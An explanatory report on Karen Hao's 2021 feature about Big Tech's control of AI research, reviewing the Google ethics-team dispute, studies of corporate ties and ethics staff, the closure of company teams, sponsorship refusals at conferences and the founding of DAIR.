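# Karen Hao's 2021 article "Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control" and the evidence on corporate AI ethics teams

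## What the article says and what kind of evidence it is

*Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control* is a feature article by Karen Hao about researchers who want to reduce large technology companies' control over artificial intelligence research. MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it on 14 June 2021, when Hao was its senior AI reporter. She is an engineer and had previously worked as a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz, according to the Goethe-Institut's profile *Karen Hao*. In the article, "Big Tech" means Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon, Microsoft and Apple.

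The article came after a dispute at Google. Computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led the company's Ethical AI team, a research group of about a dozen people. Gebru left on 2 December 2020 after disagreeing with managers over a research paper. She says she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

In this report, an ethics team is a group that a company employs to study and reduce the social harms of its own AI. Its members do publishable research and advise colleagues. In a December 2020 interview in MIT Technology Review, Gebru told Hao that other groups at Google inundated her team with requests, and that the team struggled to stay out of emergencies long enough to think ahead. The team also wanted people from outside computer science. To fill two posts for social scientists, its members went through about 300 applications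 by hand because they worried that recruiters would screen out certain groups of candidates.

The disputed paper was about large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Gebru later told The Markup, a US news site that investigates technology, that these models look for patterns in text and predict which words are likely given everything that came before them. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, the public had little direct contact with such systems. Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review on 4 December 2020 that the models had grown larger and more popular over three years and, under the right conditions, were extraordinarily good at producing text that looked meaningful. She also described this research as core to Google's business, which made a critical paper by Google's own staff awkward for the company.

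### The argument

Hao's argument starts with profit. Deep learning, a technique in which layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from examples, let the five companies monitor users, recommend news and products to them and, above all, target them with advertisements. Google's advertising business took in more than $140 billion in 2020 and Facebook's $84 billion. Both sums cover all advertising, so they indicate how much the companies had at stake but not how much of it deep learning earned.

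The companies put part of this wealth back into research. Hao cites Google's parent company, Alphabet, which bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $600 million in 2014 and then spent hundreds of millions a year on its work. She also cites Microsoft, which signed a $1 billion deal with OpenAI in 2019 for the right to commercialise its algorithms. Neither sum was large for the company paying it. DeepMind's price was less than half of one per cent of Google's advertising revenue in 2020, which helps explain why universities found it hard to compete.

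Hao writes that the companies became large investors in university AI research and heavily influenced its scientific priorities. She adds that a growing number of ambitious scientists either moved to a company full time or held posts at both a company and a university. Funding and employment influence research in different ways. A grant can steer a project even if its leader works only for the university, and a professor who also works for a company may need its permission to publish.

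Other reporters were making similar points at the time. In the spring of 2021 Fast Company, a US business magazine, examined a research grant program that Amazon funded jointly with the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of computer science. Nine of the first ten lead researchers funded were men, and all ten were white or Asian. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the magazine that Amazon had "a lot to lose" from some of the proposals AI ethics researchers were making. Her comment fairly describes a conflict of interest, but it does not show that Amazon's involvement led to any grant going to a less critical project. Ten awards are also too few to say much about who gets funded.

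The hardest step to prove is that company priorities then shape the whole field, including people whom no company pays. Gebru suggested one way this could happen when she told Scientific American that researchers under a corporate agenda start by pretending they have all the data and chips in the world, then ask what they can do with them (Satyanarayana, *Timnit Gebru*, 2026). She finds this unexciting and thinks nobody can innovate that way. If she is right, the influence reaches well beyond those who take the money, because reviewers and hiring committees will compare everyone's work with results that only a rich company can afford to produce. A simpler explanation for part of this trend is that large models worked well, as Hao reported in 2020, and scientists tend to move towards methods that work. Company spending and scientific success probably reinforced each other, and it is difficult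 to say how much each contributed to the shift.

The word "reclaim" in the headline implies that AI research once belonged to somebody else. On Gebru's account, returning it to universities would not be enough. In the December 2020 interview, she rejected a simple contrast between academia and industry, saying that both work within the same racist and sexist paradigm, which people learn at university and take with them to companies. People also move back and forth between the two and attend the same conferences. She said researchers needed more choices than corporations and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

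The Lifeboat Foundation (2021), a nonprofit that reposts technology news, listed the article on the day it appeared, with a two-sentence summary that describes the movement in the title. According to the summary, Big Tech has set the global research agenda for years, and groups like Black in AI and Queer in AI are now upending the field's power dynamics "to build AI that serves people". The two groups support Black and queer researchers, whom the field has tended to leave out.

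Gebru and Abebe founded Black in AI in 2016. It began as an email to several people, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*, and soon held workshops at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research. Inioluwa Deborah Raji came across the 2017 workshop by chance. She was the only Black engineer at a startup and was thinking of leaving the field, shocked by the lack of concern about what she saw as obviously racist patterns in the company's data. At the workshop, she saw people like herself who had succeeded in the field for the first time. Her story helps show how who works in AI can affect what gets researched, because the person who noticed the fault in the data was also the one closest to leaving. It is one person's recollection on a grant-making foundation's website, so it should be treated only as an illustration.

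Black in AI was never wholly separate from the companies. Samy Bengio and Jeff Dean, two senior figures in Google's AI research, attended the same 2017 workshop, where, as Gebru remembers it, they suggested she come and work for Google. Google Research also sponsored the group. On 10 May, five weeks before Hao's article, the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), the last a group for under-represented researchers in language technology, publicly condemned the dismissals of Gebru and Mitchell and voiced concern about continuing that sponsorship. The groups in Hao's story were therefore weighing their own dependence on corporate money while opposing its influence.

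A company can also hire from Black in AI, or pay for its workshops, without giving the people it brings in any power over products or publication. Gebru told Hao that if people at the margins have no power, nobody has an incentive to listen to them. She wanted the people most affected by a technology to have a very big say from the very beginning. In *Design Justice*, Sasha Costanza-Chock warns that research which involves a community without giving it control can be extractive, meaning that the researchers take knowledge and leave little behind. A contributor to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) cited that warning the same spring, when interest in participatory methods was rising.

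### The article among Hao's other work

Hao had been reporting on the dispute since its first week, and published a summary of the disputed paper two days after Gebru's departure. Its co-author Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had asked the magazine not to publish the paper itself, because the authors did not want such an early draft in circulation. Hao spoke to Gebru by video on 14 December, and Gebru expressed much of the later article's argument as her own opinion. She wanted more independent research and outside oversight of the companies, and she thought that universities and conferences should reconsider how much company money they accept. She did not conclude that companies should stop doing ethics research, but she wanted labour and whistleblower protection for the ethics researchers who stay inside. Without it, she said, they risked doing what Mitchell called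 "fig leaf" work, which hides a problem without changing anything.

Earlier in 2021, Hao investigated Facebook's responsible AI team in an article she lists in *Selected Writing* as "How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation". *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* summarised its finding: the team concentrated on algorithmic bias, the tendency of a system to treat some groups worse than others, rather than misinformation. Hao wrote on Twitter that the staff were not corrupt but "trapped in a rotten system". The case broadens the argument beyond the Google dispute, which was about whether a finished paper could be published. A company that chooses which problems its ethics team works on has less need to block papers, because the unwelcome research may never begin.

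By April, Hao's attention had shifted from ethics to power. She interviewed Kate Crawford, a scholar of the material and political side of AI, for *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (2021). Crawford said AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, because it is made from minerals, human labour and records of what people say and photograph. The June article applies a similar question about power to the research community. TIME's sympathetic *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022) later framed Gebru's work in the same way, presenting her as wanting the field to look beyond biased systems and ask who has the power to determine its future.

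Hao then extended the argument to other countries in a 2022 series on "AI colonialism". She thinks technology companies reproduce older colonial patterns of violence and extraction. She discussed the series on the podcast The Good Robot, in *Karen Hao on AI Colonialism and Changing the Stories We Tell*. The conversation also covered why ethics specialists, both inside and outside companies, struggle when their advice competes with profit. This is more pessimistic than the summary of the June article, in which outside groups are already upsetting the balance of power. She later covered the workers who filtered violent material out of ChatGPT (2023) and the water that AI takes from the desert (2024).

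Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* makes the colonial comparison in its title. By then her argument covered the whole industry, including its control of research. ISRF's *How Do We Escape Today's AI?*, an admiring essay on Hao, attributes her resistance to technological hype to her understanding that technology has value only when culture and society properly shape it. The essay praises her outlook but adds no evidence for or against the factual claims about companies and researchers.

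Gebru's position has changed less. In 2020 she told Hao that she could not understand how anyone still expected technology companies to regulate themselves. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she told Democracy Now! (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026) that the heads of AI companies were lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, where an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

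### What a reported feature can establish

Hao's reporting is good evidence for dates, sums of money, the order of events, and participants' own accounts of what they saw and why they acted. It is enough to establish that Alphabet bought DeepMind, for example, or that Gebru thinks the companies have too much power. Motives are harder to establish through reporting. The December interview is good evidence of how Gebru experienced her time at Google but weak evidence of what her managers were thinking. It took place twelve days after she left, the magazine edited and condensed it, and Google declined to comment on its contents. Gebru acknowledged this limit herself. She had suspicions about which executives were behind the decision but said she was still trying to figure out what had happened.

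The coverage sometimes made stronger claims than Gebru did. Hao's list of selected work gives the title of her first report as "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google", but ten days after that report Gebru told Hao that she did not think the outcome was just about the paper. Wired published a long feature on 8 June 2021, six days before Hao's, and gave both sides' explanations. Dean said that the paper was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process, while Gebru spoke of racism, sexism and censorship. One of Wired's sources was an employee who asked for anonymity because Google's management had not authorised them to speak. Readers of such an account learn what each side claims but not which side is right.

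This kind of reporting can't show how typical the Google case is, because reporters look for conflict. They have little to write about when an ethics team quietly persuades engineers to change a product, or when everyone ignores the team, so the published cases could make ethics teams look weaker or stronger than they usually are. The Facebook investigation makes it less likely that Google was a single exception, but two companies chosen because something had gone wrong there are still a poor sample.

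The claim about scientific priorities leaves the cause unclear. If researchers with company funding publish more on the subjects companies care about, the money may have changed what they study, or the companies may have chosen people who already worked on those subjects. In the second case, the field would still shift toward those subjects, because the chosen groups can hire more students and buy more computing power. Interviews with a few scientists cannot separate these possibilities. That would take records of many researchers' funding and publications from before and after the money arrived.

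## Studies of company influence and of ethics teams at other firms

Wider studies are needed to judge whether the Google case is typical. Researchers have counted links to companies across whole departments and conferences, and a few have interviewed ethics staff at several firms.

### Counting industry ties

An industry tie is a researcher's or paper's link to a company through employment, co-authorship or funding. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies they called Big Tech. The 14 include the five companies in Hao's article and others such as IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI. Many professors published too little about their funding to be classified, and the paper's percentages exclude them.

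| Group | Grant or award from Big Tech | Any financial tie to Big Tech |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | 77 of 149 known (52%) | 125 of 148 known (84%) |
| 49 professors with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 known (58%) | 32 of 33 known (97%) |

"Any financial tie" also covers company money for a PhD or postdoctoral post, and any past job, including internships. The second row covers professors who published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

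The 97% figure covers only 33 of the 49 ethics authors. If none of the other 16 had a tie, the share would be 65%. For grants and awards, the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. It is probably below the reported 58%, because a single mention of a Google award is enough to confirm a tie, but ruling one out requires a full CV.

Among professors working on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding (58%) had received a Big Tech grant or award, the same percentage as among the ethics authors. This sample therefore gives no sign that companies singled out ethics researchers for grants.

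The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists, but Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies set out to influence universities in the same way. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that exposed their motives, and no comparable archive exists for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that long contact with a funder can change a researcher's views without anybody intending it. Contact does not always have that effect, since Mohamed Abdalla himself had been an intern at Google, which would count as a tie under the paper's definition.

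Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, counted papers instead of people. They took 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They defined Big Tech as the Abdallas' list plus DeepMind.

| Share of the highly cited papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| an author at any company | 24% | 55% |
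| an author at a Big Tech company | 13% | 47% |
| a Big Tech author or Big Tech funding | 21% | 66% |
| an author at, or funding from, any company | 45% | 79% |

People who cite this study can therefore correctly give any of four figures for 2018/19. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few major AI research papers consider negative impacts* used 79%, the figure from the broadest measure. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, rounded the same figure to nearly 80%.

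Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) posted the first version of their study on 29 June, two weeks after Hao's article. According to a blog post, *Corporate Affiliations and Funding of Machine Learning Papers* (2021), that version found company authors on 71% of the recent papers and Big Tech authors on 58%. The final version lowered these figures to 55% and 47%. Each period covers only about fifty papers, so the larger revision amounts to roughly eight papers. The rise over the decade is far bigger than that and remains after the correction, but the final numbers are the better ones to quote.

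Highly cited papers also differ from the rest in how often they have company authors. In an automated count that Birhane and colleagues cite, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019. *Irresponsible AI*, a NeurIPS workshop review that Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues posted in December 2025, mistakenly reports the rise from 13% to 47% among highly cited papers as the Big Tech share of all publications at the two conferences. Big Tech alone can't have had authors on nearly half of all papers if companies of every kind had authors on only about a third.

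The review's main argument, which does not depend on that number, is that Big Tech steers the field towards ever larger, general-purpose systems, which suit companies with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and that this causes environmental and social harm. The review also reports that the share of new AI PhDs from US and Canadian universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020, and that seven of the 12 members of the NeurIPS board in 2025 had company affiliations. These figures are good evidence that companies have a strong position in the field. The argument that this position leads to particular harms relies on selected literature, and the authors openly write to persuade their colleagues to act.

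A newer count points to a much smaller role for company money. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Companies of all kinds, not only Big Tech, had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public or non-profit bodies had funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

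This does not contradict Birhane and colleagues. Gnewuch and Ruas counted acknowledged grants, and a Google employee does not need to acknowledge a salary from Google. They also included rarely cited papers, and their database lacked NeurIPS. They suggest that the count fell after 2020 because companies were moving away from conferences. Meta, for example, released its report on the LLaMA language model without going through one. If so, the count could fall while company control grew, because outside reviewers would see less of the work.

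### From ties to influence

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) criticises earlier studies for treating the share of company affiliations as if it were influence. Birhane and colleagues' own data show why that matters. If company ties made authors keep quiet about the harm their work could do, mentions of harm should have become rarer as the share of papers with ties rose from 45% to 79%. But only two of the 100 papers mention any possible negative effect, and both appeared in 2019. One is about machine-written fake news, and the other, which had co-authors at Facebook and DeepMind, introduced a set of language tests called SuperGLUE.

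None of the 2008/09 papers mentioned harm, although more than half of them had no company tie, so the later rise in ties cannot have started the silence about harm. Two papers are too few to show that ties do no damage, and authors might have begun discussing harm sooner in a field with less company money. But someone who saw only the 79% and the near-total silence could easily assume that one had caused the other.

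The sample also includes the paper that introduced PyTorch, a free software library from Facebook that academics and companies use to build AI systems. The paper counts as tied to a company, but it contains no finding about society that an employer might want to soften. As a popular tool, PyTorch influences research by making some kinds easier than others, which is closer to Hao's claim about research priorities than to any claim about false results.

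Researchers also have good reasons to work with companies. Abdalla and Abdalla, who want AI ethics research to be financially independent, acknowledge that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies give access to systems they guard as trade secrets. Some faults, such as abusive language, may appear only in very large models, which few universities can afford to build. Banning all collaboration would therefore protect independence but deprive researchers of some of the most useful evidence. It would be better for companies to give access without having any say over publication, though they have little reason to do so.

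### What companies publish

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) studied companies' own research in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. The version updated in January 2026 covers peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022 by firms that held at least one US patent in AI. They used software to identify "responsible AI" papers, meaning those on the ethical and social effects of AI. Of the 519 firms that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published at least one such paper.

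In the title, "depth" refers to the quantity of research. The 100 leading AI firms devoted a smaller share of their AI research to these questions than the 100 leading universities did, though IBM, Google and Microsoft published at rates comparable to elite universities. Google, which parted with its ethics researchers Gebru and Mitchell, was thus among the most active companies in the field. This suggests that the number of ethics papers a company publishes is a poor guide to how it will treat one it dislikes.

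From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with a company author stayed between about 20% and 23% at three conferences devoted to responsible AI, while it rose from 29% to 37% at ten mainstream AI conferences.

Ahmed and colleagues measured breadth of topics by comparing the abstracts of 391 papers written entirely by company staff with those of 10,408 written entirely by academics. The company papers concentrated on technical subjects, such as explaining a model's outputs and measuring fairness, and referred less often to human rights and the environment. The paper at the centre of the Google dispute was therefore unusual for a company, since one of its subjects was environmental cost. Excluding jointly written papers made the comparison clearer but removed the cases in which academics might have broadened a company's interests.

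In a check of 500 papers, the software labelled 92.4% correctly. Errors at that rate could still distort the results when the papers of interest make up only a few per cent of the total. Two other classification methods gave the same overall pattern, so the comparison between companies and universities is more trustworthy than any exact percentage.

The evidence on products is weaker. Ahmed and colleagues found that US patents cited 88 responsible AI papers by company authors, against 7,532 of their conventional AI papers. Much of that gap exists because companies write so few responsible AI papers. A separate set of AI patents cited only three such papers, but that set ends in 2018, when the main responsible AI conferences were just beginning. Patents also don't record changes that nobody would patent, such as dropping a feature.

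Half of the 50 most cited papers from the responsible AI conferences have at least one company author, and company staff alone wrote six of them, so companies can do important ethics research. But publication counts leave out work that a company stopped or kept to itself, which was the issue at Google.

### What ethics staff report

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives a closer view of that hidden work through interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics and gave an outside perspective. The researchers contacted more than 150 people through their own list of professionals, referrals from interviewees and suggestions from LinkedIn. Many refused, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants would not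 allow a recording.

The sample could be biased in either direction. People with grievances may be more willing to talk, but those with the most serious ones may have signed agreements that forbid it. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands, so the study covers more than Google. The paper is critical of the industry even though one of its four authors worked at Google Research.

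Interviewees said that engineers and product managers were mostly friendly and willing to help, but that they themselves lacked authority and resources from senior management. Ali and colleagues call this "decoupling", a term from the study of organisations for a gap between official policy, daily practice and results. A company can publish principles on fairness and hire people to apply them while its products stay much the same.

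The study found three main obstacles to ethics work. Companies organised work around launching products, so a concern that might delay a launch was likely to go unaddressed. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and harm that did not happen is hard to measure. Ethics workers also lacked formal power and had to persuade colleagues one at a time, then start again when frequent reorganisations moved those colleagues.

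Ethics workers therefore acted as what the paper calls "ethics entrepreneurs", winning support through diplomacy. This put the risk on individuals, who could damage their own position by pressing a concern too hard. The danger was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, whose experience companies often say they want. Gebru's explanation of her departure from Google, in which she spoke of racism and sexism as well as censorship, fits this pattern. The study also shows that ordinary deadlines and targets can be enough to make ethics work fail, even when nobody orders the suppression of a paper.

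The study's 25 interviews are enough to identify these obstacles but not to measure how common they are. The researchers also did not follow particular recommendations through to finished products, so the interviewees may have had more or less effect than they believed.

### Teams that closed

Some reorganisations end a team. Ahmed and colleagues mention reports of cuts to responsible AI teams in 2023, just after their data end. Two of the cases below come from that year. The technology newsletter Platformer first reported the end of a team at Microsoft in 2023 and of OpenAI's mission alignment team in 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had broken up its team. The end of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, became public when its two leaders left.

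| Team and end date | Place in the company | Known power to block a product | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, March 2023 | Advised product designers; reporting line unclear | None | Other staff already did this work; the cut was part of 10,000 layoffs | Product teams and a separate Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Part of the Social Impact group from 2022 | None; reportedly had to negotiate its proposals with other teams | Members would keep supporting responsible AI across Meta | Mostly the generative AI product group |
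| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Led jointly by the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike | None; the company had promised it a fifth of its computing power | To integrate the work more closely with other research | Other research teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Its head reported to the chief executive | None | Routine reorganisation | Members moved to other teams; its head became "chief futurist" |

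The last team is a weaker example because it had only six or seven members and mainly promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. Still, both OpenAI teams had leaders near the top of the company, and this did not save the teams. Access to senior managers helps only while those managers agree. A formal right to delay a release would at least make any disagreement visible.

In all four cases, the company said or implied that the work would continue elsewhere. That may be partly true, and an ethics specialist who works with engineers every day could have more effect than one in a separate office. But a scattered team can no longer set its own priorities or object as a group. Staff accounts also suggest that commercial pressure played a part. According to Platformer, a Microsoft vice-president told the ethics team in 2022 that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to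 customers very quickly. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both accounts resemble what Ali and colleagues heard about launches, though Leike was a party to the dispute he described.

Microsoft's case also shows why research output and influence over products should be measured separately. The company was one of the leading publishers of responsible AI research in the years before it closed a team that helped designers apply such ideas.

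Four closures cannot show how often ethics teams fail, because quietly effective teams don't make news the way closures do. Ahmed and colleagues list less dramatic examples. IBM released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, and Salesforce, a business software company, has had an Office of Ethical and Humane Use since 2018. Such offices may prevent harm that the public never hears about, or they may have as little power as the teams in the table. The available descriptions come largely from the companies and rarely mention a product that an ethics team stopped.

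## Checks from outside: refused funding, DAIR and legal protection

After the Google departures, some researchers refused the company's money, Gebru set up DAIR, an institute that did not need it, and lawmakers slowly began to consider legal protection for people who work on AI. These were attempts from outside the companies to give people the power to object without losing a job or a budget, which corporate ethics teams lacked.

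### Refusing Google's money

In early March 2021, the executive committee of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) suspended Google's sponsorship. FAccT is a leading academic meeting on the social effects of algorithms, and Google had sponsored it every year since it began in 2018. Gebru and her co-authors had submitted the disputed paper to the conference. Michael Ekstrand, who co-chaired sponsorship, told VentureBeat that taking Google's money that year would not be in the community's interests and would impede the conference's strategic plan. Gebru had helped found FAccT, but Ekstrand said she had no part in the decision.

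The committee did not ask Google to do anything in return. Ekstrand told Times Higher Education that this was a pause while the organisers revisited their sponsorship policy, and that Google would then be on an equal footing with everyone else. DeepMind, which had the same parent company, remained a sponsor.

The following year, FAccT's steering committee went further and voted to reject both Google and Meta as sponsors for 2022, according to *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023). The conference commissioned the review from two of the committee's own members. DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, still gave $75,000 in 2022, a fifth of the total and as much as any other sponsor.

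The review also shows what a conference risks by turning sponsors away. Sponsors contributed $365,000 towards FAccT's 2022 costs of about $787,000. At the top rate, Google and Meta would have added $150,000. Registration fees brought in $187,000, while the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's own fee cost $336,500. (Barocas and Hildebrandt put these essentials at $386,500, but the items in their budget add up to $50,000 less.) A one-off gift of $223,000 from ACM would have covered the gap in 2022, but it was about to run out. Without sponsors, the conference would probably have cut travel grants and support for under-represented scholars first, which would have hurt those least able to afford the trip.

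Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee was rejecting whichever companies had recently been in the news, even though other sponsors had much in common with them. Eighteen of the committee's 72 members also had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Seven of those members were at Microsoft, including Barocas, whom the review describes as having a conflict of interest.

The refusals did not last. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) lists Google DeepMind and Meta among that year's nine funders, along with Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. By then DeepMind had merged with Google's main AI research group, so the old distinction between them no longer applied. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now states that accepting money does not imply endorsement, and it requires a vote on any sponsor that draws two objections from the steering committee.

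Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Canada, applied for a Google research award in November 2020, partly because he thought the company was building a very strong ethical AI team. In March 2021 Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies use AI to detect emotions, and he turned it down, according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN Business report published by KTVZ. He wrote that he might work with Google again once its leaders had reflected on their decision, addressed the harm and committed to critical research. The award came with no conditions, so he was not objecting to control over his project. His department had enough money for him to manage without the award, and he acknowledged that many researchers could not do the same.

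Google said it had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to decline one. A single refusal doesn't show how many researchers disapproved, because those who object may never apply. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, for example, received $30,000 from Google in 2018 but later said he would no longer accept its funding. Still, Google made hundreds of grants a year and could easily do without either researcher. The larger risk was to its reputation among the academics it wanted to hire.

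On 10 May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP ended their sponsorship relationship with Google. They cited its dismissal of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley, a recruiter. They wanted Google to allow research critical of its products, hire more diverse staff and respect Indigenous and minority communities' data. They invited its leaders to a meeting and backed the demands of Google Walkout, a group of Google workers.

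Google workers had proposed a more direct remedy that March. Their statement, which Inside Higher Ed covered, called on conferences to refuse to review papers that company lawyers had edited. It also asked universities to stop taking Google's money until the company accepted research standards that outsiders could enforce. FAccT's policy prevents sponsors from choosing papers or speakers, but neither that policy nor refusing sponsorship addresses the central issue, which is that an employer can change or stop a paper before its staff submit it.

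The three groups gave up modest sums by Google's standards. The Next Web (2021), citing Wired, put the loss at $20,000 a year for Queer in AI and $15,000 for Widening NLP. About 95% of Widening NLP's event costs in 2021 went on travel, registration and similar support, according to its *Sponsor Policy*, so the lost money would mostly have helped people attend.

Widening NLP was accepting Google's sponsorship again by December 2023, when Google Research's *Google at EMNLP 2023* (2023) described the company as a "Major Sponsor" of the group's workshop. At the group's 2022 rates, that would have cost a company of Google's size $20,000, more than the group had given up. The record is less clear for Queer in AI and Black in AI. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) mentions sponsorship of Women in Machine Learning and LatinX in AI, but not of either group. Queer in AI shared a workshop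 with the two sponsored groups that year, and NeurIPS's *Google Talk* (2025) shows a Google session on the programme. This suggests that relations had improved, but it doesn't show that Queer in AI took any money.

The company can also end the relationship. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*, Google removed more than 200 groups from its list of organisations it supports in early 2025, and diversity groups were the largest category. Campaign for Accountability could not tell whether Google had stopped paying the groups or only stopped listing them. Either way, a group that depends on such money has little leverage over a sponsor that is willing to withdraw it.

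Google reportedly changed its rules on research publication and diversity hiring, but probably not because of the refusals. The changes came out of an internal investigation that Google opened after Gebru left. It announced the results on the day it fired Mitchell, before FAccT, Stark or the three groups had refused anything. When an employee asked about outside researchers' increased scepticism of Google's papers, Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI, replied that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI, although those researchers would still have no way to see whether the company had removed anything from a paper.

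### An institute without company money

Gebru was already raising money for an independent institute when Hao's article appeared in June 2021. She launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) that December, on the anniversary of her departure, with $3.7 million from foundations. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the funders as the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 more the following March.

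DAIR started under Code for Science and Society (CS&S), a nonprofit that hosts research and technology projects. In such arrangements, an established charity receives grants for a new group and handles its administration, so the group can start work before it has its own legal structure. Safiya Noble, a scholar of bias in search engines, and the engineer Ciira wa Maina advised Gebru on the launch.

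Alex Hanna, a sociologist from Google's Ethical AI team, became DAIR's director of research. Hanna announced the move on leaving Google in February 2022, though some sources date it to 2023.

DAIR differs from a typical AI laboratory mainly in whom it employs. In a May 2022 talk, Gebru said that researchers usually learn from people with direct experience of a problem, then publish the results under their own names. DAIR instead made Meron Estifanos, an advocate for refugees with no technical training in AI, a paid research fellow whose name would appear on the work. Paying and crediting her partly addresses the worry about extractive research. Stanford HAI's report on the talk (2022) also describes Gebru's wish to slow the pace of research and free staff from constant publication deadlines.

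One of DAIR's first fellows, Raesetje Sefala, used satellite images to trace how the racial segregation of South African neighbourhoods changed over time. She worked from Johannesburg and came from a township in Limpopo province. Her main innovation was a method for building the set of images, not a new algorithm, and Gebru said in Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* that such work is very hard to publish in machine learning. CS&S already listed the study as recent research on the day DAIR opened, so it is better evidence of the kind of work Gebru wanted to support than of what the institute had made possible.

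Other research concerns data workers, who label the examples from which AI systems learn. Milagros Miceli, a DAIR fellow, studied annotators in Argentina and Bulgaria. In Bulgaria, Syrian refugees worked from English instructions, although most spoke Levantine Arabic. A company that looks only at the finished labels may blame careless workers for poor data when the fault lies in instructions the workers could not easily read.

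Miceli and colleagues later took this further in the Data Workers' Inquiry, where workers study their own workplaces and publish their own findings in formats including essays and films. The workers decide which questions matter and can describe conditions that an employer would be unlikely to disclose. However, participants are unlikely to be typical of all data workers, so the project is better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are.

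DAIR also lists among its work "Many models for many people", which argues for small AI systems that community organisations build for particular tasks. Gebru thinks that researchers who begin by asking whether a method generalises end up building something that works well for nobody. This is too strong as a general rule, since large general-purpose models now handle many tasks well. Her case is stronger for languages and needs that attract little commercial interest, where a small group may have the best data and the best idea of what people want.

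### How independent DAIR can be

DAIR can publish papers without a technology company's approval, which is the kind of independence most relevant to the Google dispute. Its financial independence is less clear. Communications of the ACM suggested to Gebru that technology executives support or even lead most philanthropic organisations. She replied that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted, so funders backed its general vision rather than a specified project. But she did not know how long the money would last, and she hoped to earn some revenue to avoid catering to a particular group of funders. She said she wanted DAIR to reach a point where it was "relatively independent", implying that it was not there yet.

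Unrestricted grants stop a foundation from steering each project, but the foundation still chooses whom to fund and whether to renew. The Rockefeller Foundation, for instance, said it was supporting DAIR's efforts to document AI's harms to marginalised groups. DAIR probably wanted to do this work anyway, but a researcher who came to think those harms were smaller than expected might hesitate to say so shortly before a renewal.

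Barocas and Hildebrandt raise the broader objection that many foundations are funded by industry fortunes and invest their endowments in the market, often in the same companies a conference might be trying to avoid. They also note that foundation money is limited, so an academic conference that gives up corporate sponsors may compete with civil society groups for grants. The two already shared a funder on a small scale, as MacArthur gave FAccT $10,000 in 2022 and was one of DAIR's founding funders.

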